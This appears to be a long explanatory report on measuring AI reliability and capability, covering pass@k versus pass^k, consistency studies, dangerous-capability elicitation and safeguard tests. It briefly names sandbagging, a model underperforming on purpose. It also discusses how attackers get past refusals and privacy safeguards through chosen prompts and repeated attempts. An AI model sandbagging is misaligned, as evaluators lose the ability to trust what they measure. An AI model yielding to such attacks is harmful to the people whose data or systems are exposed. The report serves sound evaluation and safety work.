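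A common shortcut for pass^k is (c/n)ᵏ. If a model succeeds in four of five runs, the shortcut gives a pass^3 of 0.512. The estimator gives 0.4, because only four of the ten possible groups of three runs contain no failure. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that the shortcut in effect draws runs with replacement, so one lucky run can count several times. In the smallest example, a task with p = 0.5, two runs and k = 2, the true pass^2 is 0.25.

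| Successes in two runs | Probability | Shortcut | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.375 | 0.25 |

The shortcut gives partial credit for one success in two runs, even though there is no pair of successes. The corresponding shortcut for pass@k, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, errs in the opposite direction, averaging 0.625 in this example when the true value is 0.75. The shortcuts therefore make a model's best and worst cases look closer together than they are, especially with few runs.

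Another mistake is to calculate pass^k by raising the benchmark's average success rate to the power of k. If a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, its pass^3 is 0.5, but this method gives 0.5³ = 0.125. The tester has to calculate pass^k for each task first and then average the results.

Even the correct estimators are imprecise for a single task after only a few runs. A model that succeeds five times out of five could still have a success probability as low as 0.55, since it would then have about a 5% chance of five successes in a row (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). The average over many tasks is much more reliable.

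Each of the n runs also has to be a complete attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes code that instead counts the unit tests within one submission as runs. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, although both programs failed. The paper demonstrates this with invented submissions, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is. Its proposed replacement, "reliability@k", has a misleading name, because it is pass@k applied to complete attempts and so rises as k grows.

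Finally, runs may not be independent, because they can share a cache or a prompt template (*Measuring the Unmeasurable*, 2026). Suppose a task always succeeds on 70% of days and always fails on the others because of changes at the provider. A tester who does all eight runs on one day will see eight identical results, so pass^8 will average 0.70. With each run on a separate day, it would average only 0.058. If the task will recur over months, the test runs should be spread out too.

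### A steady model and an erratic one

This example uses two new invented models. The steady one always solves the same 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The erratic one has a 0.7 probability of solving each task.

| Score | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| pass@2 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| pass^2 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| pass@8 | 0.60 | 0.9999 |
| pass^8 | 0.60 | 0.058 |

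The erratic model leads by 10 points on one attempt and by 40 points on pass@8. The steady model leads by 54 points on pass^8, and it is already ahead when a model has to succeed at a task twice in a row.

The difference comes from how p varies between tasks. For k = 2 the relation is exact. If p̄ is the average success rate and V is the variance of p over the tasks, then

pass^2 = p̄² + V and pass@2 = 2p̄ − p̄² − V.

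For a given average p̄, more variation between tasks raises pass^2 and lowers pass@2 by the same amount. This variation, V, is 0.24 for the steady model and zero for the erratic one. For any k, pass^k ranges from p̄ᵏ, when every task has the same p, to p̄, when the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

The erratic model can be the better purchase even though the steady model has a higher pass^8. If every customer makes one request and all failures are equally serious, the erratic model fails 30% of customers and the steady one 40%. The steady model's advantage is that its failures are predictable. With the steady model, but not the erratic one, an insurer can find out in testing which requests the model cannot handle and send those to staff, leaving it only requests it always gets right.

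pass^k also describes the same task repeated, not a job made up of different tasks. If a job consists of eight tasks drawn at random from the benchmark, the steady model completes all eight with a probability of only 0.6⁸, or 0.017. The erratic model's probability is still 0.058.

#### The Cover@τ curve

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *BEYOND PASS@k*, propose a curve that contains both ends. Cover@τ is the share of tasks that a model solves with probability at least τ:

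Cover@τ = (number of tasks with p ≥ τ) / (number of tasks).

At a low τ, the curve shows how many tasks the model can solve at least occasionally, and at a high τ, how many the model solves dependably.

| τ | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 0% |

The area under the curve equals the average success rate, here 0.60 and 0.70. Dragoi and colleagues also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of the curve:

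pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ Cover@τ dτ.

Replacing (1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ with τᵏ⁻¹ in the same argument gives pass^k. At k = 8, the weights centre on a τ of about 0.11 for pass@8 and about 0.89 for pass^8. If one model's curve is never below another's, that model is at least as good on both scores at every k. The ranking can therefore reverse only if the curves cross, as they do here just above τ = 0.7.

Drawing the curve accurately takes many runs. With five runs per task, the erratic model would succeed at least four times on about 53% of the tasks, so its measured Cover@0.8 would be about 53%, although the true value is zero. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks more coarsely, into those an agent solved on every run, on some runs and on none. This sorting also depends on the number of runs, since further runs can only move tasks into the middle group.

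### What customer-service tests show about agents

In each τ-bench task, a language model plays a customer, and the agent under test must resolve the customer's request by talking to them and calling tools, while following company policy, for example on who may change a booking. Consistency matters because two customers with the same claim should get the same decision.

*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translated and adapted three of the benchmark's domains for Japan and tested 18 models. The table gives the average success rates, in percent, of six of these models over three runs.

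| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.7 | 84.5 | 99.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3 | 81.6 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7 | 83.0 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83.3 | 85.1 | 96.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.3 | 77.5 | 84.5 |

These averages limit what pass^3 can be. If runs are independent, Claude Fable 5's pass^3 on the telecom tasks is between about 98% and 99%, while Qwen3.5-397B, which has the best retail average at 85.1%, could have a retail pass^3 anywhere from 62% to 85%. An average near 100% leaves little room for inconsistency, but the retail averages don't show which of these models would treat the same customer the same way every time.

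Yano and colleagues also found two faults in the English benchmark that affect repeated-run scores. Its software retried runs in which the model gave an empty or malformed reply, and it left them out of the results if the problem persisted. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave empty replies in 75 of 150 airline runs but still scored 93.3%. Counting such runs as failures lowered its score to 28.7%. Leaving out failed runs especially distorts pass^k, because a task with one success and two discarded failures looks like one the model always solves.

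The second fault is that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In one kind of invalid task, the customer's instructions don't specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent has to guess. With two cards, even a perfect agent would succeed only half the time. On that task it would score close to zero on pass^8 and close to 100% on pass@8, so it would look unreliable because the task was ambiguous.

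A low average in these tests can still come from the prompt. Kimi-K3 scored 82.5% on the English retail tasks under the corrected scoring but 49.1% on the Japanese ones. The original prompt includes an instruction to produce output in JSON, a data format, which led Kimi-K3 to send raw JSON to customers in the Japanese tasks. Yano and colleagues accept that its score may be too low and plan to remove the instruction.

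#### Scores at both ends

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on a wide range of work, including office workflows and professional consultations, and ran every task three times. It reports pass@3, the share of tasks a model passes at least once in three runs, as the model's capability ceiling, and pass^3, the share it passes all three times, as its reliability floor. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3, at 70.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, at 81.4%. The average includes marks for partly finished tasks, so variation between runs may not be the only reason that different models lead on the two measures.

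In a separate experiment, the team made tools fail at random, for example through time-outs. Pass@3 remained fairly stable, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 percentage points, because models often recovered from a fault in at least one of three runs but not in all three. A best-case score measured with working tools can therefore remain accurate in a deployment with unreliable tools, but the worst-case score will be too high.

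A model's worst-case score also depends on its settings. On the general tasks, raising the reasoning budget from low to high increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 by 23.6 points, but GPT-5.4's by at most 3.7. Comparing the two at low budgets would penalise Gemini for a setting that a deployer can change.

#### Answers that earn partial marks

Some answers are only partly right. A reply to a medical question, for example, may give most of the necessary advice but omit a warning. For such answers, the equivalent of pass^k is the expected lowest mark among k answers to the same question. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test built from health conversations, calls this measure worst-at-k.

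Suppose four answers to one question score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, an average of 0.7. The lower score is 0.8 in three of the six possible pairs and 0.3 in the other three, so worst-at-2, the average of these lower scores, is 0.55. Worst-at-4 is 0.3. As the number of answers grows, the worst score falls slowly if the answers are of similar quality and quickly if the model occasionally gives a very bad one. Harsh marking can produce the same drop as bad answers, so the low scores need the same regrading as a low score under one prompt.

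### The Princeton reliability study

The broadest comparison of agents' consistency is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The team left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

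Each model did every task five times. If p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded on a task, the study defines

outcome consistency = the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks.

A task's outcome consistency is 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if four agree, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. A model that fails all five runs scores the same as one that succeeds in all five, because the team wanted to measure consistency separately from accuracy. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, and they often failed to repeat a success.

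With five runs, this measure somewhat overstates consistency. A model that solves each task with probability 0.7 has a true consistency of (2 × 0.7 − 1)², or 0.16, but chance agreement between runs raises the expected result to about 0.33. The shortcut for pass^k has the same bias, which inflates the scores of inconsistent models most.

#### Rephrased instructions

The team also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. Prompt robustness is the accuracy under the paraphrases divided by the accuracy under the original wording, capped at 1. This ratio varied widely between models, whereas most models handled tool errors and changes in data formats well. Most frontier models lost little accuracy to rephrasing on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA.

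Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench has few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading does little damage. On GAIA, a similar misreading can lead to a different web search. An insurer should therefore not assume that a model that tolerates rephrased refund requests will also tolerate rephrased research questions. The measure can also miss instability on individual tasks because it compares averages, where gains on some tasks can offset losses on others.

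#### Smaller models can be as consistent

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Consistency here also includes whether a model takes similar actions and uses similar resources on each run. One suggested explanation is that larger models know more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more.

This result is a weak reason to buy a small model. A model that fails every task on every run has perfect outcome consistency but a pass^k of zero. The team saw signs of this on GAIA's harder tasks, where some models became more consistent, probably because they kept failing. Larger models also did better on robustness, calibration and safety. For someone who needs repeated success, pass^k is a better comparison because it counts only consistent success.

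The temperature settings may have contributed too. The team set temperature to zero wherever possible, but users couldn't change it on the reasoning models, so those ran with their providers' defaults. Any extra randomness from those defaults would lower the reasoning models' measured consistency.

#### Has reliability improved?

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than the team's overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability (how well a model's stated confidence matches its results). Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. A ceiling effect may explain part of the slow growth, because two thirds of the robustness score measures tolerance of tool errors and format changes, and most models already scored near the maximum on both.

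The study covers two benchmarks with one agent harness each, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that another harness could give different results. The τ-bench results are particularly uncertain because, with only 26 tasks, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 10 points. Setting temperature to zero may also make agents look more reliable than they are at settings chosen for accuracy.

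#### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in consistency, since one may fail on the same tasks every time and the other on a different set each time. Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that reliability needs no separate measurement because a model that is always right is also always consistent. They accept this for perfect accuracy, but reply that current models are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making harder tests as models improve.

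The range of possible pass^8 values shows when the objection holds.

| Average success rate | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6% | 70% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

When a model's average success rate is 99%, measuring pass^8, the chance that it succeeds in all eight runs of a task, adds little. At 90%, pass^8 can distinguish a dependable model from one that fails at least once in most sets of eight runs. Claude Fable 5 averaged 99.4% on the Japanese telecom tasks, which implies a pass^8 of at least 95%, so the average is nearly enough for that test. The same model averaged 90.7% on the airline tasks, which allows a pass^8 anywhere from 46% to 91%, so there pass^8 has to be measured separately. These limits apply only to repeated runs under the tested conditions.

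### Does reinforcement learning trade one end for the other?

Developers often train a model in two stages. The first produces a base model. In the second, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

In 2025, several research teams reported that the trained model scores higher at pass@1 but that the base model overtakes it when both get very many attempts. Some concluded that reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve. According to Dragoi and colleagues, later studies found that the range grew in some subjects and shrank in others. Another reply was that a base model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, so an attempt should count only if the reasoning is correct too.

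Dragoi and colleagues object that pass@k at large k can reward guessing. In one set of probability problems, the test answers take only 30 different values. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. But picking among those values at random would solve about 97% of the problems within 100 attempts.

The comparison used Cover@τ to score the base model and versions trained by several methods. The table shows the percentage scores of the base model and two of the trained versions on an integration task.

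| Model | One attempt | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 |
| Trained with GRPO | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| Trained with KL-Cov | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 |

Both trained versions beat the base model at both thresholds. GRPO solved more problems than KL-Cov when the bar was success in at least a fifth of attempts, but fewer when it was at least four fifths. A buyer who compared only their single-attempt scores would see almost no difference.

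On a harder version of the probability problems, the base model did well only for τ below about 0.01, so its lead came from problems it solves less than once in a hundred attempts. For a problem it solves 1% of the time, a user would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one right answer, and would also need a way to recognise it.

The guessing argument is strongest for short numerical answers. A model can't write a correct 200-line program by picking from 30 options, so a rare success on such a task is better evidence that the model can do it. The experiments also used only one small base model from 2024.

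In a newer comparison on business workflows, where guessing is much harder, Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen-3.8-27b on 507 tasks in five kinds of business, before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised the average success rate in all five by 4 to 15 points. The two versions no longer differed significantly at pass@5, and their scores were almost the same at pass@20, but the trained version had higher estimates for pass^5 and pass^20.

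Training therefore seems to have made the model solve tasks more dependably without enabling it to solve many new ones. The base model did not overtake the trained model within 20 attempts, but that is far too few to test a claim about thousands of attempts. Observed success rates rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126, although chance accounts for many of the smaller changes. A firm that replaces a model with a retrained version should check the tasks it already relies on, even if both the average and pass^k have gone up.

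### When a deployer can use pass@k

A firm can benefit from a high pass@k only if it has a verifier (a dependable way to recognise a successful attempt) and failed attempts do no harm. Formal mathematics meets both conditions, because a program can check each proof and a wrong proof wastes only computing time. In *FATE* (2025), a benchmark of formal algebra proofs, o3 solved 24.8% of the problems in one tier at the first attempt and 51.3% within 64 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 11.6% to 45.3%, so the extra attempts narrowed the gap from 13.2 to 6 percentage points. On the hardest tier, no model found any proofs, and giving every model the same larger budget would not have changed the ranking there.

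An imperfect verifier limits what retries can achieve. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the firm uses the first answer it accepts. With unlimited attempts, the chance that this answer is correct is

p / (p + f(1 − p)).

If f is 5%, this comes to 69% for a task with p = 0.1 and only 17% for one with p = 0.01, whereas pass@k approaches 100% for both. Retries are thus least trustworthy on hard tasks, where the difference between pass@1 and pass@k is often largest. (Letting several answers vote needs no verifier, but it helps only if the right answer is the most common one.)

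Agents often don't meet the second condition. Each attempt can take dozens of tool calls and change the files or accounts the agent works on, as Jiang and colleagues point out, so testers have to reset the environment between runs. A live customer account can't be reset this way. If an agent cancels the wrong flight on its first attempt, canceling the right one on the second doesn't undo the mistake. For this work, the relevant scores are the average success rate and pass^k, while pass@k at most shows that better training or checking might help.

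Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between agents that assist people and agents that act alone. A programmer who reads each suggestion before accepting it acts as the verifier and can easily ask for another, so an assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be useful. The same failure rate may be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds without review. Attackers can also retry, and may need only one success in many attempts.

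## Dangerous-capability tests, where the highest score decides

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could do serious harm if it or its user tried, for example by breaking into a company's network. Unlike most deployers, an attacker can often recognise a successful attempt. The attacker can see whether an exploit has opened the target machine, and can keep changing prompts, tools and budgets until one does. For a developer deciding how closely to guard a model, the serious mistake is therefore to underestimate its best-case score.

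Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A tester who gives a model poor tools or stops it early may record a failure where a determined user would succeed. One genuine success proves that the model can do the task under the conditions tested, but a failure doesn't show that it would fail under other conditions. Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result a little, but in these tests that error leads to too much caution.

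*CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, accepts best-of-k scores as upper bounds for risk governance, but not for comparison with single-attempt scores at a fixed budget. Such a bound covers only the conditions tested, and an attacker may find others in which the model scores higher.

### What raises the measured ceiling

#### Larger compute budgets

An agent uses tokens for everything it does, including reading tool output and planning its next step, and testers usually cap the total. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, raised this cap on hacking tasks. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with the security company Irregular, covers models released up to November 2025. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million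 to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which many attackers could afford.

A cap on tokens lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* takes the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 289 cyber and software tasks, and compares its token count with the time a skilled person would need. The token count grew roughly as that time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long takes an agent about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens.

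AISI also estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 at the frontier. The second increase is less certain because the longest task in AISI's cyber suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure must be an extrapolation.

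More compute doesn't help everywhere. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models with larger budgets on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, over scores at the highest budget that published tests typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Gain |
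|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks show small gains partly because their budgets less than doubled. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget grows from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench is the real exception, since a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. A model can run a program to see whether it works, but it had no comparable way to check medical advice. McFadyen and colleagues also say that the harness or the grader may have hidden an improvement. The FrontierMath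 result comes from only 12 problems, and its gains varied widely between models.

#### More attempts

In the same study, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. In half of the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it only confirmed that the answer was saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with correctness feedback and 9.3 without it. Such feedback is often realistic in a dangerous-capability test, because an attacker whose target stays locked also learns that the attempt failed.

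A tester can also divide a fixed number of tokens among several independent runs. Ten short runs solved 60.6% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions at least once, while one long run solved 41.7%. On FrontierMath the figures were 65.3% and 62.5%, but the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Testers who want the highest score therefore have to try both methods.

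Irregular proposes measuring what a success costs:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes.

If a run costs $10 and 2% of runs succeed, a success costs $500 on average. That may be little to pay for access to a company's network, even though a 2% success rate looks harmless on a leaderboard. Cost per success also helps in choosing a token budget for each run. It starts high because very short runs rarely succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail anyway. The measure leaves out the risk to the attacker that a failed attempt on a live network will alert the defenders.

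#### Harnesses and tools

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks 18 models by how well they attack a defended test network. To isolate each model's own ability, Booz Allen had it issue commands one at a time, without a menu of tools or other supporting software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, and its Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. Booz Allen then connected Claude Sonnet to an attack harness, which supplies tools, memory and feedback. Booz Allen says that Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos with this harness.

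TNW's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes this as closing a 67-point gap. The size of the gain is unclear, however, because "rivaled" is not a score. Booz Allen also sells cyber defence, so it benefits from alarming results. Even so, the ranking of bare models is a poor guide to which of them an attacker could use.

Better-known harnesses do not always raise a model's highest score. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests whether commercial coding harnesses improve on the general-purpose ones that METR, a research organisation, uses for its own measurements. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, then estimated the length of task each model completes half the time. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's harness for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, and Codex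 beat METR's harness for GPT-5 in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code to 32 million also barely changed its result.

This may be partly because developers built these products for people who check on the agent's work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its initial plan to the end even after the plan had produced a poor solution.

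The METR and Booz Allen results are compatible because METR compared one complete agent harness with another, while Booz Allen compared a harness with almost no harness. Once a model has working tools and can see the results of its actions, further work on the harness may help much less. The best harness can still differ between models. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. GPT-5 did better with Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and executes the highest-rated one. Using either harness for both models would have underestimated one of them.

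#### Fine-tuning and versions without refusals

A model that refuses a task scores the same as one that can't do it. Booz Allen gave OpenAI's general model a task that involved evading detection, and the model refused. A version that OpenAI had tuned for cybersecurity carried out the same task. A tester with access only to the general model would not have learned whether it could do the task.

Developers therefore need to run dangerous-capability tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, and to test separately whether the safeguards hold. The case for doing this is strongest with open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI points out that users can strip the safeguards from such a model and that the developer can't withdraw the copies.

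Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular kind of work, can change both which tasks a model refuses and which it can do. Booz Allen's comparison demonstrates only a change in refusals. To measure a change in ability, a tester would have to compare the tuned and untuned versions on tasks that neither refuses.

### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 provides the clearest recent measurement of how much a harness can affect a leading model's score, although it is not a dangerous-capability test. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how efficiently it acts compared with people.

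ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI launched the model in September 2026. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same restricted set of games.

The harnesses differ in what information they preserve. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation grows long, the adapter replaces older material with a summary (compaction).

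OpenAI had argued for these two features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examines its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

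ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the scores in percent, the gap between them in percentage points, and the cost of each run in thousands of dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | 38 | 21 |
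| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | 41 | 19 |
| Xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | 37 | 18 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | 26 | 17 |

Effort doesn't explain the gap between the two headline scores, although they come from different effort levels. With effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so chance could account for the small differences within the Provider Adapter column. But chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the harnesses, which is at least 35 points at every effort level.

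The Provider Adapter, which produced the higher scores, also used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast on the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses. Each of the 12 runs still cost more than $10,000, the limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy, so strictly enforcing that limit would have cut them all short.

ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like comparison, because that harness gives models from every provider the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter result measures how well a model performs with the context-management features its own provider designed. ARC Prize now publishes both results, with separate labels.

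OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with Astra's higher score, 99.9%. Many readers then saw that score next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made this comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's settings isn't fairly comparable with 99.9% either, because it comes from the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder than the restricted set.

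If these games were hacking tasks, decisions should be based on the 99.9% score. The Provider Adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use, so an attacker with access to the model would have no reason to use the lower-scoring setup.

ARC Prize has good reason to keep a plain harness in its own benchmark, because a test of general intelligence should exclude strategies that people build into the harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score largely measured the work of the people who had built a strategy into the harness. A dangerous-capability test should include that work, because an attacker who cares about one target can build a harness for that target alone.

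### What developers' frameworks ask for

Several developers have written policies that link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it needs, including OpenAI with its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI says it regards any one-time elicitation of a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound, in a passage quoted by AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Under that rule, a low score alone can't establish that a model is safe to release.

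OpenAI combines automated tests with "deep dives" led by experts. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that developers can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, so the company needs automated tests that it can repeat frequently. The deep dives matter for elicitation because an automated test with a fixed harness will keep missing any capability that the harness fails to bring out.

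The framework's highest level, Critical, requires safeguards while a model is still in development. In August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI decided how to treat the model without having established that it had reached this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that internal evaluations and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI therefore based its decision on the highest capability the model might have. If the rule had required a measured score above the threshold, weak elicitation could have delayed the safeguards.

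Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, includes Risk Reports and external review of them, and covers how Anthropic selects reviewers and what access they have. An earlier revision, from April, lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request such reviews and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes. Access matters because readers can't tell from a published score whether the model was weak or the tester gave up early. A reviewer who can read the transcripts, or run the model with a better harness, might find out.

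### Why the true ceiling stays unknown

If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth by comparing the final score with the score at half the budget:

g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2.

The result, g, is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model solves 60.0% of tasks at 25 million tokens and 61.5% at 50 million, g is 1.5 / 0.301, or about 5. The team treats a curve as flat when g is below 1. By this standard, all ten models it examined on AISI's cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

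However, two late successes in 355 runs (five runs of each of these 71 tasks) are enough to classify a curve as rising. One model's classification is therefore weak evidence, but the same result in all ten models is much stronger.

A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its ceiling either, because a time limit, a cap on the number of steps or poor handling of long histories can also stop progress. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of five models both levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

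A test can also be too easy to measure a model's full capability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's cyber suite with only 2.5 million tokens, so the suite could no longer establish the length of the longest task they could complete. Finally, a model may underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging as an area for research.

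Developers' incentives create a different problem, because a developer benefits from a high maximum score in a launch announcement and a low one in a safety assessment, and can get both by choosing different settings. TNW reports that after Astra's launch, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell, and the company said it was considering whether to reverse the change. Customers comparing products need the score for the version on sale, but a safety assessor needs the 11.5% because it shows that the model is capable of more than customers can currently get from it.

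## Safeguard tests, where the lowest score decides

A safeguard test checks whether a model keeps to its limits, including under pressure. It may measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, ignores hostile instructions in the material it reads, or stays within the task its user set. An attacker will look for the condition in which the safeguards fail, so an average score across conditions is a poor guide to what the attacker will find.

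*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested whether models would give away personal data from confidential documents. GPT-5 withheld the data on 52.5% of the prompts, one of the best results. But its results varied widely across the six kinds of prompt, from no leaks on one kind to leaks on 93.4% of another. Against someone who wants the data and can choose how to ask, GPT-5's score is at most 6.6%.

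### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt to get past a safeguard has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker's pass@100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and the safeguard's pass^100 is the remaining 37%.

Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose a model faces 50 situations, and an attack works half the time in one of them and never in the other 49. The average success rate is again 1%. But 100 attempts in one randomly chosen situation have only a 2% chance of producing any success, because the attack never works in 49 of the 50. An attacker who can choose the weak situation will almost certainly succeed. A failed attempt can also make later ones more likely to work if the attacker learns from it, or less likely if it alerts the defenders.

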